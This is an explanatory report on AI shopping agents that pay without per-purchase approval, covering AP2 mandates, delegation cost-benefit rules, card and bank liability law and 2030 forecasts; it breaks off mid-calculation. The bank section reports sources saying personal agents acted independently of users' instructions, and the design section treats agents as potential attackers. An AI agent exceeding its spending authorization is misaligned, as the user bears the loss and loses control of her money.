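# The economics of AI agents that buy without asking for approval each time

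## What does it mean for an AI agent to buy without asking?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. An AI buyer is an agent that searches for goods or services, chooses among the offers and pays. Its principal is the person or firm whose money it spends. The industry calls this agentic commerce, a term that covers both a chatbot that suggests a toaster and a program that spends a company's money while its staff are asleep. The two have different economics, so they need separate names.

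Suppose Ana needs to restock coffee, oat milk and dishwasher tablets. She can ask an AI which coffee is good value, then fill the cart on a supermarket's site and pay herself. Or she can have an agent fill the cart, glance at the three items and $41.60 total on her phone, and approve the purchase with a fingerprint. Both are assisted purchases, in which AI recommends products or fills the cart and a person confirms.

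In the remaining arrangement, Ana tells the agent on Sunday that it may spend up to $50 a week on groceries, at either of two supermarkets, until the end of March. On Thursday the agent compares the two supermarkets, orders from the cheaper one and pays. Ana finds out from the receipt. Her instruction is a standing authorization, meaning permission given in advance, with limits, for the agent to pay without asking again. Thursday's order is a delegated purchase because nobody confirmed it.

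The same model could be used in all three arrangements, which differ in who decides at the moment of payment. People feel quite differently about handing over that decision than about AI shopping in general. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for shopping over Black Friday weekend, but this doesn't measure how many would let it pay.

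### Search cost, willingness to pay and consumer surplus

Suppose the most Ana would pay for a bag of coffee, her willingness to pay, is $9. Her usual shop charges $8, so buying there gives her a consumer surplus of $1, the difference between the two. She suspects that another shop sells the same bag for about $6.50, but checking would take ten minutes, which she values at $2. This $2 is her search cost. Because it is more than the $1.50 she would save, she buys the $8 bag.

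If an agent does the checking for five cents' worth of computing, it finds the $6.50 bag and Ana's surplus rises to $2.50. After paying for the computing, she is $1.45 better off than before. Her usual shop loses a sale and may or may not cut its price in response.

Nearly all of this gain comes from comparing the shops, so Ana would get most of it from an agent that compares them and then asks her to approve. Approving takes her a minute of reading and tapping, which costs 20 cents at her rate. That hardly matters for a bag of coffee, but it is twenty times the price of a one-cent purchase.

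### What a standing authorization contains, and who can check it

Ana's instruction has a budget, a list of sellers, a category of goods and an expiry date. If she only types it into a chat window, the supermarket and the card company cannot verify what she allowed. They would have to rely on the agent's report of it, and language models sometimes misread instructions.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and an industry body now looks after it. AP2 turns the instruction into digitally signed records, called mandates, that the other parties can verify. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two types. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and by what means, and it goes to the companies that handle the money. Each mandate starts out "open", as a set of limits, and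 becomes "closed" once there is a particular cart with a particular total.

For a purchase in the user's absence, the steps run roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code with no language model in it, shows them to Ana. She authenticates with a fingerprint, and the surface signs. The mandates include the agent's own cryptographic key, so another program cannot use them.
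2. Ana leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the cart, including its prices.
3. The agent writes closed mandates for that exact cart and signs them with its key. Both contain a hash of the cart, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters an item or a price.
4. The credential provider, which is the company holding Ana's card details, compares the closed payment mandate with the limits in the open one. If everything fits, it issues a payment token.
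5. The merchant compares the cart with the limits in the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

The designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, so every check has to run in conventional, predictable code. If a check fails, the purchase stops. A merchant can also bring the user back to approve the final cart, which turns the delegated purchase into an assisted one.

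Ana's Sunday instruction translates into these mandates only in part:

| Ana's instruction | Nearest AP2 limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 a week | Maximum per payment, weekly repetition, total budget | Credential provider and card network |
| Either of two supermarkets | Allowed merchants; allowed payees | Merchant; credential provider and card network |
| Groceries | None by category, only a list of acceptable items | Merchant |
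| Until the end of March | Expiry time on each mandate | Every party that receives the mandate |

AP2's limits on spending are well developed, but its limits on goods are much more rigid. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives the example of a permission that an agent may use monthly, at most twelve times, with a separate $1,000 cap on total spending. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a checkout can be limited only by merchant and by specific item, and the cart must match the item list exactly. One example there allows one pair of shoes, red or blue, plus one pair of socks, so a cart with only the red shoes fails. Ana can therefore authorize "this coffee or that coffee, and this oat milk", but not "groceries" or "whichever of the three has run out". Developers may define new types of limit, so this gap in version 0.2 is probably not permanent. The protocol also recommends the shortest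 expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, which is hard to reconcile with a permission that runs until March.

The mandates can show that an agent stayed within its limits, but not whether the user gained much consumer surplus from the purchase. In the documentation's sample transaction, the user authorizes the agent to spend up to $200 on one model of limited-edition sneaker from one merchant within one hour, and the agent buys it for $199. Every check passes, and every check would still pass if a shop across town had the same pair for $120.

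A $200 cap is a fair hint at how much the buyer is willing to pay, which a merchant would like to know. AP2 puts the cap in the payment mandate, which does not go to the merchant in its role as seller. But the protocol also lets a merchant act as its own payment processor, and such a merchant could see the cap.

### Three other protocols

AP2 deals with permission. Other protocols cover other parts of a purchase, and three of them come up often:

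- The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, is for passing an order from an assistant such as ChatGPT to a shop, which, as OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes, accepts or declines it, takes the payment and handles delivery.
- The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, is for payments between programs, and Visa (2026) lists cloud computing and API calls (requests that one program makes to another for data or a service) among the things agents would buy with it.
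- x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is for paying for a single web request in digital dollars as part of the request; the name, as Fortune (2026) notes, comes from the web's old error code 402, "Payment Required".

They can work together. One of the code samples for AP2 has an agent pay through x402 while its user is away.

### From comparison bots to Muse

Automated price searches and automated ordering both predate AI agents. In 1995, the consulting firm Andersen released BargainFinder, a program that listed the prices of a music CD at several online shops but could not buy it. Amazon's Subscribe & Save, launched in 2007, sends the same item on a fixed schedule, and its Dash Replenishment service, announced in 2015, allowed printers to order ink. These are delegated purchases because nobody confirms each order, but the customer has already decided what to buy and where. OpenZeppelin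 (2026), a blockchain security firm, similarly distinguishes scheduled payments, which follow a preset rule, from agents that choose the merchant and price as they go.

Language models let one program do both. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It could fill a supermarket basket, but it handed control back to the user for card details and asked before placing an order. Coinbase launched x402 that May, for purchases that don't involve a shop page. In September 2025 Google announced AP2, and OpenAI introduced ACP along with Instant Checkout, which let users buy inside ChatGPT by confirming each step.

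OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) attributes the removal to weak uptake. The payment systems kept developing, however. Stripe and Tempo launched MPP two weeks after the removal. At the end of April, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and released version 0.2. This version added payments with no human present, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

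Meta then launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop across the web for its user, on September 8, 2026. OpenAI announced a rival personal agent called dots three weeks later.

### Which consumer agents still ask

As of early December 2026, the best-known new agents do ask before they pay:

- Muse asks. Stripe, whose Link wallet handles the payments, states that consumers approve the total in the chat for every purchase. Link then pays with the user's saved payment method or, at shops that do not accept Link, with a single-use card for the approved purchase. (Amazon blocks Muse altogether, as Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, reports.)
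- OpenAI's dots ask. They pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which opened on November 13 to US subscribers of the Pro plan, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, adds that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.
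- Google's Buy for Me is unclear. Chen (2026), in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*, writes that it completes a purchase automatically once the price and brand conditions are met. As Google originally presented the feature, the shopper got a price alert, confirmed the details and then tapped a button. Google may have dropped that step since, but one article on a small news site is thin evidence for it.
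- Amazon's Auto Buy does not ask. Amazon added it to its shopping assistant Rufus in November 2025. The shopper names a price, and the assistant orders the item when Amazon's price falls that far. This is a delegated purchase, but of one chosen item at one shop, so it is closer to the self-ordering printer than to Ana's agent comparing supermarkets.

Asking for approval also protects buyers less than it seems to. Techlicious cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding tool Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic worries about "approval fatigue", where people stop reading what they approve. The high approval rate does not prove this, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. People may also read more carefully when a prompt shows a dollar total. But if Ana taps "approve" every Thursday without reading, she is effectively delegating the purchase without the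 $50 limit she would have set in a standing authorization.

The clearest current examples of delegated purchases are agents buying data or computing from other programs through x402 or similar systems. OpenZeppelin cites a report by the firm Keyrock that puts the median payment by such agents between one and ten cents. At 20 cents a minute for Ana's time, reading an approval request would cost more than the payment itself.

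## When is it worth letting an agent buy unasked, and who bears its mistakes?

Demand for AI buyers depends on how much they improve purchases that people want to make anyway. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives two main reasons for using one. The agent may choose better than its user would, for instance because it reads every review. Or it may choose about as well, or even somewhat worse, but save the user most of the effort. Ana's grocery agent mostly saves effort. She could check every order herself, so she needs to know how bad its choices would have to be before checking is worth her time.

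A simple rule gives an answer. Let c be the cost to Ana of checking and approving an order, e the chance that the agent has made a mistake she would have caught, and L what such a mistake costs her. If she delegates, she saves c every time and loses L in a fraction e of cases. Delegating therefore pays when

c > e × L

Suppose a proper check takes five minutes, worth $1 at her rate of 20 cents a minute, and the agent gets one order in fifty wrong, so e is 2%. The break-even loss is $1 ÷ 0.02 = $50. She should let the agent buy unasked if a mistake would cost her less than $50, and have it ask if it would cost more.

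L can be very different from the price. If the agent buys a $200 coat in the wrong size and the shop collects it for free, Ana loses a few minutes. If it buys a $60 non-refundable train ticket for the wrong day, she loses all $60. At a 2% error rate, her expected loss on the ticket is $1.20, more than the $1 of attention she saved. So she can sensibly delegate the coat but not the ticket.

| Situation, with c at $1 | Calculation | Limit |
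|---|---|---|
| Agent errs 2% of the time | $1 ÷ 0.02 | Loss of $50 |
| Better agent, errs 0.5% of the time | $1 ÷ 0.005 | Loss of $200 |
| 2% errors, returns recover 90% of the price | $50 ÷ 0.1 | Price of $500 |
| 2% errors, Ana would miss half of them when checking | $1 ÷ 0.01 | Loss of $100 |
| 2% chance of one mistake that repeats over ten orders | $1 ÷ (0.02 × 10) | Loss of $5 per order |

The last row covers correlated errors. Suppose the agent has taken "coffee" to mean decaf and will keep ordering it for ten weeks unless Ana corrects it. Checking the first order would prevent ten losses, so it is worth $1 of her time if each loss exceeds $5. She can then delegate again. If the mistakes were unrelated, she would need ten checks to catch them all, and the limit would stay at $50.

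A good approval screen weakens the case for letting an agent buy unasked. If it lets Ana catch every mistake in one minute, c falls to 20 cents and the limit to $10. The approval prompts in Muse and dots may therefore suit many purchases, regardless of Meta's and OpenAI's legal views on them. The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing $50 as no worse than a certain loss of $1. It is worse for someone with very little money in the bank, so her limit should be lower.

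### Why coffee comes before sofas

The rule favors small or reversible purchases because both keep L low. Repetition also helps. Writing a standing authorization takes Ana perhaps ten minutes, or $2 of her time. If a typical grocery mistake costs her $10, each delegated order saves her $1 minus 20 cents of expected loss, or 80 cents, so the authorization isn't worth writing for a single purchase but is by the third. Repeated orders also show her how often the agent is wrong, which she can only guess at first.

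For the smallest purchases, where approval takes more effort than the item is worth, people who don't delegate usually won't buy at all. Shahidi and colleagues expect such cases to matter a great deal, because cheap agents make it worth attempting things people would otherwise skip.

However, they expect adoption to start in markets where people already hire human agents, such as property, job search and investment. Stakes there are high, the options are numerous and most people have little experience. This conflicts with the rule less than it seems to, because people can use an agent without letting it commit their money. A home buyer benefits a great deal from someone else's search but still signs the contract personally. If choosing the wrong house costs $20,000 and the agent errs 2% of the time, a check that catches its mistakes is worth $400 on average. Even a full eight-hour day of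 checking would cost only $96 at Ana's rate.

Mistakes are also more likely when preferences are hard to describe. A house seller mainly cares about price and speed, as the same chapter notes, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, from commute to window size, and small errors in describing them add up. Ana can specify dishwasher tablets in one line but would struggle to specify a sofa. So for many large purchases, both e and L are higher.

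She need not fix one rule for a whole category, either. The chapter argues that agents must learn when to act and when to defer to the user. An agent with a decent estimate of its own uncertainty could buy the usual coffee unasked, and ask when the brand is out of stock and it has to guess at a substitute. (Its maker may prefer fewer questions: Meta, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, is counting on fees from its agents' checkouts.)

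### What people say they will hand over

Surveys from late 2026 find considerable reluctance to let agents buy, including the low trust in AI to handle transactions that Wahba reported. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, describes consumers who hesitate to let agents spend and want to confirm purchases themselves. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, reports European research finding that people are comfortable with advice from AI, but most are not yet ready to give an agent control of their money.

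This supports the claim that people accept advice before they accept delegation, but a single answer about "transactions" or "control of money" can't show whether they would delegate buying coffee before buying a sofa. People have long used Amazon's Subscribe & Save for household goods, which is probably better evidence on that point, although they choose the products themselves.

People who refuse to delegate small purchases may be worried about losing more than the purchase price. If the price were the most they could lose, the rule would make them look overcautious. Refusing to delegate a $20 purchase to save $1 of attention, for example, would make sense only if the agent wasted the whole $20 more than 5% of the time. But if there is a 1-in-2,000 chance that an order ends with a criminal taking $5,000 from the account, the expected loss is $2.50. That is more than the $1 of attention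 saved, so Ana should not delegate even a carton of oat milk.

A hard $50 cap reduces that $2.50 to 2.5 cents. The cap works only if the agent holds a payment method with the limit built in, not the password to Ana's bank account. How much she should worry about the $5,000 depends on who would have to repay it.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

The user generally bears the agent's ordinary mistakes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If Ana's agent mistakenly buys decaf within its limits, the purchase binds her. She has to rely on the supermarket's returns policy, because US federal law gives no general right to return online purchases. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, but perishable food is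 exempt and the buyer usually pays return postage.

Return rights lower L, which encourages people to delegate. They also move part of the cost to sellers, giving them a reason to describe products in ways agents can't easily misread. They do little to make the agent's maker more careful, since the maker pays for neither the mistaken purchase nor the return postage.

If the supermarket sends something other than what the agent ordered, the supermarket is responsible, as it would be if Ana had placed the order herself. She can dispute the charge with her card company.

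### When the agent exceeds its limits, or a criminal takes it over

US law caps a credit card holder's loss from unauthorized use at $50, and Visa's and Mastercard's zero-liability policies usually waive even that. But a charge is unauthorized only if whoever used the card lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 cap did not apply because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily.

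If courts treat an AI agent like that associate, a limit that Ana only typed into a chat window will not help her much. She would have a stronger case with a signed AP2 mandate, which the company issuing the payment token should have checked. Without such a record, the bank has little basis for judging whether the agent exceeded her limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

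Debit cards and most electronic transfers come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which also limits the customer's loss, to $50 if she promptly reports a stolen card or password. But the limit generally doesn't cover transfers by someone she gave the card or password to, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Congress passed the act in 1978, and it is unclear how it applies to a password given to software. If a criminal steals the password from the agent, Ana has a much stronger case, because she never gave it to the criminal.

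EU law may suit standing authorizations better. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a customer has eight weeks to reclaim a payment taken through a merchant if she had not agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. If an agent spent $90 on Ana's usual $40 grocery order, she would seem to qualify for a refund, although the directive's drafters did not have AI buyers in mind.

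Merchants normally absorb the cost of online card fraud, unless the cardholder's bank authenticated the buyer, in which case the bank does. Ana isn't there to authenticate when the agent pays on Thursday. If the card networks accept her fingerprint from Sunday as authentication, merchants will be glad to serve agents, and banks will want tight limits in every authorization. If the networks don't accept it, merchants have a reason to turn agents away.

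Visa and Mastercard are writing new authentication requirements, liability models and spending controls for agents, according to an industry source quoted in American Banker's *How AI is breaking the financial services learning curve*. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that both networks have also released products for managing agent risk and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents.

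### What the banks did in late 2026

Six banks warned in September about fraud, privacy and payment risks from shopping agents (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). According to Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, banks were detecting personal agents inside customers' accounts in October, and sources at several banks said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions.

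That month Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase all restricted outside agents. According to Albu (2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Bank of America will keep its restriction until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes. The bank also wants a person to approve money leaving an account, which would rule out delegated purchases paid for from that account.

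In November, Citi made customers solely responsible for whatever a third-party agent instructs the bank to do. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), Citi treats an agent's instructions as authorized "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" from the customer, and it accepts no duty to investigate. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, reports that PNC and Citizens are also making similar moves and that Wells Fargo's start date is November 24. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, summarizes the banks' message to customers as being that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

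The change has a limited effect on shopping because Citi's agreement covers wires and other transfers made through its website or app, not card payments to a shop. An agent that pays with a single-use card never needs to log in to the bank. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also voids any agreement by a consumer to waive her rights under it, so for transfers the act covers, who bears the loss still depends on what counts as authorized. California is now examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

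The banks' caution is also weak evidence that agents make many mistakes, because banks have a financial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from a checking account, where the average US rate is 0.1%, to an account paying 3.3% or more. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on the non-interest-bearing deposits of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings.

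If terms like Citi's hold up, L for an agent with Ana's bank login could be everything in the account, which is a strong reason not to give an agent the login. Because Ana would bear the loss, the bank would have little reason to build better checks on what an agent may do. The agent's maker would be affected only if worried customers stayed away.

### What changes if someone else pays

Suppose Ana's bank or the agent's maker refunds 80% of each loss. She bears only a fifth of it, so her limit rises from $50 to $250. When a mistake would cost between $50 and $250 in total, she delegates even though the expected loss is greater than the value of the attention she saves, because someone else pays for most of the loss. With full refunds, she has no reason to check anything. The $50 that card law leaves with the customer is a fairly good compromise because she still has a reason to set sensible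 limits, but an emptied account won't ruin her.

A bank that has to give full refunds will try to keep agents out or limit what they can spend, since it can't improve their choices the way their maker can. If a maker's agents handle 10 million purchases a year and the average mistake costs $20, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves $2 million a year. A maker that refunds its users would spend up to that amount on the improvement, while one that doesn't would spend only what it expects to earn back from customers who notice the difference.

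Customers may currently struggle to get redress from an agent's maker. Backbase's *AI in banking* argues that many consumer AI tools probably come with arbitration clauses that block it, which would leave the bank as the only party a customer can turn to. Backbase sells software to banks and benefits from worrying them, but the concern is plausible.

Shahidi and colleagues consider the choice between negligence and strict liability unsettled. Under negligence, a maker pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so users still pay for the mistakes of a carefully built agent and have a reason to check large orders. Under strict liability, the maker pays regardless of fault. It would then work harder on accuracy, but would probably also have the agent ask for approval more often and refuse risky purchases.

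The EU's new product liability directive has been described as the most advanced attempt so far to deal with the problem. It extends strict liability to software, for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Ana may therefore have a claim against the manufacturer if her agent buys a faulty heater that burns down her kitchen, but the directive doesn't cover her loss if the agent pays twice the going price for a heater that works.

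A maker that did accept these losses would also have to worry about correlated errors. Suppose its agents place a million orders a day, with a 2% chance of a $20 mistake on each. If the mistakes are independent, the maker pays out about $400,000 every day, give or take a few thousand dollars, and can cover this with a fee of 40 cents an order. If all the agents run on one model and fail together, it pays nothing on 49 days out of 50 and $20 million on the other. The average is the same, but a small company could go bankrupt before its users got their refunds.

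## How much do agents buy now, and can the forecasts for 2030 be trusted?

The four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday are the busiest of the year for US online shops, and in 2026 they were the first large test of the new consumer agents. Muse was eleven weeks old. Several companies published figures, which are hard to fit together at first sight:

- Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders that agents placed, according to Landymore. Over the same weekend of 2025 it had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds.
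- Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, saw agents place 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an agent completed itself, from finding the product to paying.
- AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% on Cyber Monday, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe counts people who click a link in an AI service and land on a shop's site.
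- Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, had forecast $75.8 billion in what the headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) calls "AI-driven sales".

### Where the factor of 3,800 comes from

Salesforce's $75.8 billion is about 3,800 times Stripe's $20 million. Part of the gap comes from coverage. Salesforce was forecasting worldwide sales over seven days, and 财联社's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元 AI及智能体将影响758亿美元销售* (2026) gives the total as $357 billion, about nine times Stripe's $40 billion. The remaining factor of more than 400 comes from how each figure defines AI's role. Salesforce expected AI to influence 21% of sales, whereas agents placed about 0.05% of what Stripe processes.

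A sale counts as AI-influenced if AI played any part in it. When Ana asks a chatbot which coffee is good value and then buys a bag herself, the whole $8 counts. This measure barely reflects the growth in buying by agents. Salesforce's figure for the same week of 2025 was about $67 billion, so Salesforce was expecting growth of 13% in a year when agent orders on Forter's network grew 197-fold.

After the weekend, Salesforce reported that one in five shoppers had started with AI, and that brands with their own AI shopping agents grew sales 69% faster than traditional retailers (The Agile Brand Guide, *The First Agentic Holiday Season*, 2026). The 69% figure compares growth rates (for example, 8.5% against 5%). Brands that install such agents may well have been growing faster already.

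Adobe's measure is much narrower than Salesforce's, but a person still does the buying. A Bain analysis that Wahba cites found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Adobe found that a visit from an AI service brings in 103% more revenue than other visits. Together, these figures imply that people who clicked through from an AI made at most about 2% of online purchases by value, or roughly $300 million of the $15.6 billion Americans spent on Cyber Monday. So most of Salesforce's 21% must be purchases in which AI was involved more loosely than by giving the shopper a link to the shop.

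The 197-fold rise starts from a very small base. Forter approved $9.9 billion in orders from people and agents over the holiday weekend. If agents accounted for 0.05% of that, the same share as at Stripe, they spent about $5 million. At Forter's average of $218 per agent order, that would be about 23,000 orders. Dividing by 197 would give about 115 orders for the same weekend in 2025.

Stripe's growth figures have a similar problem. Agent spending reached 115 times its September 1 level, a pace of over $1 billion a year, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). That implies agents spent about $24,000 on September 1, a week before Muse came out. The amount could be nearly twice that, because $20 million in four days is a faster pace than $1 billion a year. Forter's count rose only 16-fold over roughly the same period, probably because it already included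 orders from ChatGPT.

### What share of online sales agents have

Dividing $20 million by $40 billion gives 0.05%, or one dollar in 2,000. This is a rough figure, for several reasons:

- The $20 million is from 2026 and the $40 billion from 2025. If Stripe grew by 19%, as Forter's total volume did, the share is 0.042%.
- The $40 billion includes payments that no shopping agent could have made, such as one company paying another for software. It also covers many countries, while Stripe's Link wallet for agents works only in the US and Canada, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*, notes. Both push the share down.
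- Stripe misses some agents. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that Link served about 200 agents, but that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't yet using it for agent purchases. Amazon's Auto Buy is missing too.
- Stripe misses some shops. Adyen (2026), a rival that processed $49 billion over the weekend, handles payments for many large retailers, and an order there probably enters Stripe's agent count only if the agent paid with Link.

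Other evidence points to a very small share. Adobe's figures for Black Friday, the weekend and Cyber Monday add up to $41.5 billion in US online spending, which by coincidence gives 0.05% again. The true share would be 0.2% only if Stripe were missing three-quarters of all agent spending. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts agents at one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Agent orders on Forter's network were 2.2 times the size of direct purchases, so 0.016% of orders would be around 0.036% of spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, reports that Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing firm Accenture Song, put agents at less than 1% of US purchases over the weekend, which is compatible with all of these estimates.

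Bain's estimate is the outlier. Faisal cites Bain as estimating that agents make 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and account for 0.2% of their value. That would make the average agent order half the size of other orders, whereas Forter finds that it is more than twice the size. Perhaps Bain's estimate includes many small orders outside North America, such as meals that people order through chat apps in Asia. Estimates of agents' current share by value differ by a factor of about five.

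### How many of these orders a person confirmed

Stripe's $20 million holiday total doesn't separate assisted purchases from delegated ones, but most of it was probably assisted. Muse's users approve the total of every purchase, and Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of the sales. Muse also accounted for roughly two-thirds of the spending on that network by agents that pay through Link. If Stripe's mix was similar, people confirmed at least $13 million of the $20 million. The remaining $7 million is the most that could have been delegated, since other agents may also ask for approval. That would be less than 0.02% of online spending, not counting x402 payments between programs.

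Agents have mostly made purchases where a mistake costs enough to make checking worthwhile. Air tickets, travel and accommodation made up over 40% of agent spending through Stripe in the first half of November, according to FinWave Japan. On Black Friday, retail was the largest category, at 63%. On Forter's network, the average agent order over the three months to late November was $509 for travel and $249 for physical goods, and only 26% of agent orders were under $50.

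The cheap, repetitive orders best suited to delegation are hard to find in the data. This may be because early users are richer than most people, and because Black Friday shoppers are likely to be looking for expensive items such as televisions. The holiday figures are also better evidence about purchases that users approve on a screen than about purchases that agents make under a standing authorization.

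### What the forecasts for 2030 count

The best-known forecasts come from McKinsey, Bain, Morgan Stanley and Edgar Dunn, a consultancy for the payments industry. Digital Commerce 360 reports McKinsey's and Bain's forecasts in separate articles. Morgan Stanley summarizes its own in *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025), and McPherson (2026) describes Edgar Dunn's in *Agentic Commerce Just Got Its Numbers*. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) is more recent.

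| Forecaster | Its business | Date | Region | Size in 2030 | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Management consulting | October 2025 | US | Up to $1 trillion | Retail revenue that agents "orchestrate" |
| McKinsey | Management consulting | October 2025 | World | $3–5 trillion | The same |
| Morgan Stanley | Investment banking | December 2025 | US | $190–385 billion (10–20% of online sales) | Spending through "agentic shoppers" |
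| Bain | Management consulting | After Black Friday 2025 | US | $300–500 billion (15–25%) | Purchases that agents "initiate, influence or complete" |
| Edgar Dunn | Payments consulting | April 2026 | World, to judge by its size | $2.9 trillion (29%) | Retail payments from agentic commerce |
| EMARKETER | Market research | September 2026 | US | Nearly $300 billion (15%) | "AI-driven commerce" |

The dollar amounts and percentages imply that Morgan Stanley, Bain and EMARKETER all expect US online sales of about $2 trillion in 2030. They disagree only about how much of that to credit to AI. McKinsey's $1 trillion would be half of that market. But an agent can also "orchestrate" a purchase that someone makes in a physical shop, so the right comparison may be with all US retail, which is several times larger.

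Bain's definition excludes shopping that relies only on AI-assisted search, recommendations or product discovery, but includes purchases that agents "influence". It's hard to see how an agent influences a purchase except by finding or recommending something. As a sign of early impact, Bain cites Salesforce's estimate that AI and agents influenced $3 billion of US online sales on Black Friday 2025. According to Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending*, the worldwide figure was $14.2 billion. The $3 billion is 25% of the $11.8 billion in that headline and 17% of Salesforce's own, larger estimate of US sales that day, about $18 billion. Both percentages are within the range that Bain forecasts for 2030, so if Bain means the same thing by "influence" as Salesforce does, the forecast had already come true when Bain made it.

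Morgan Stanley supports its forecast with a survey. About half of the people who use AI models had used them to compare prices in the past month, and 30–40% reported buying something. From this the bank estimated that 23% of Americans, which would be about 60 million adults, had bought something via AI in a single month of late 2025. A year later, Stripe's $20 million corresponds to roughly 92,000 orders of Forter's average size. The people in the survey must mostly have meant that they asked an AI and then bought the thing themselves, so their answers don't show how many of them will let an agent pay.

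Edgar Dunn forecasts that spending will grow 185% a year and reach $2.9 trillion in 2030. At that rate, spending multiplies by 2.85 each year and by about 66 over four years, so the forecast implies about $44 billion in 2026. Stripe's agents were spending at an annual rate of just over $1 billion at their peak, so Edgar Dunn either expected much faster adoption in 2026 or counted a great deal of assisted shopping. McPherson reports that Edgar Dunn says most real transactions still need a person's authorization. If 2026 spending is actually $2 billion and the growth rate is right, spending in 2030 will be $132 billion, less than a twentieth of the forecast.

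EMARKETER also starts from a high base, just under $50 billion in 2026, or about 3% of US online sales. Its forecast therefore implies only a sixfold rise in four years, about 57% a year. That growth is quite believable for shopping in which AI plays some part, but we can infer little from it about purchases made by AI buyers.

Gartner, an IT research firm, predicts that AI agents will "intermediate" over $15 trillion of business purchases by 2028. McPherson argues that the figure matters more now that consultants and software vendors plan around it. Their planning may well change what companies spend on preparing for agents, but it isn't further evidence for the figure, because the consultants and vendors are all repeating Gartner's prediction.

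These firms mostly sell advice or research to companies deciding how much to prepare for agents, and large forecasts help them sell it. Morgan Stanley has somewhat more incentive to be accurate, because its clients can lose money on a bad forecast. All the forecasts predate the 2026 holiday results, and all but EMARKETER's also predate Muse.

### How fast agent buying would have to grow

Take the low end of Morgan Stanley's range and read it strictly, as 10% of US online sales going through agents that pay. Starting from 0.05%, the share has to rise 200-fold. Over the four years from late 2026 to late 2030, the yearly growth factor g has to satisfy

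g⁴ = 10% ÷ 0.05% = 200, so g ≈ 3.8

The share would have to nearly quadruple every year, or double about every six months. Errors in the starting figure matter less than one might expect, because the fourth root shrinks them:

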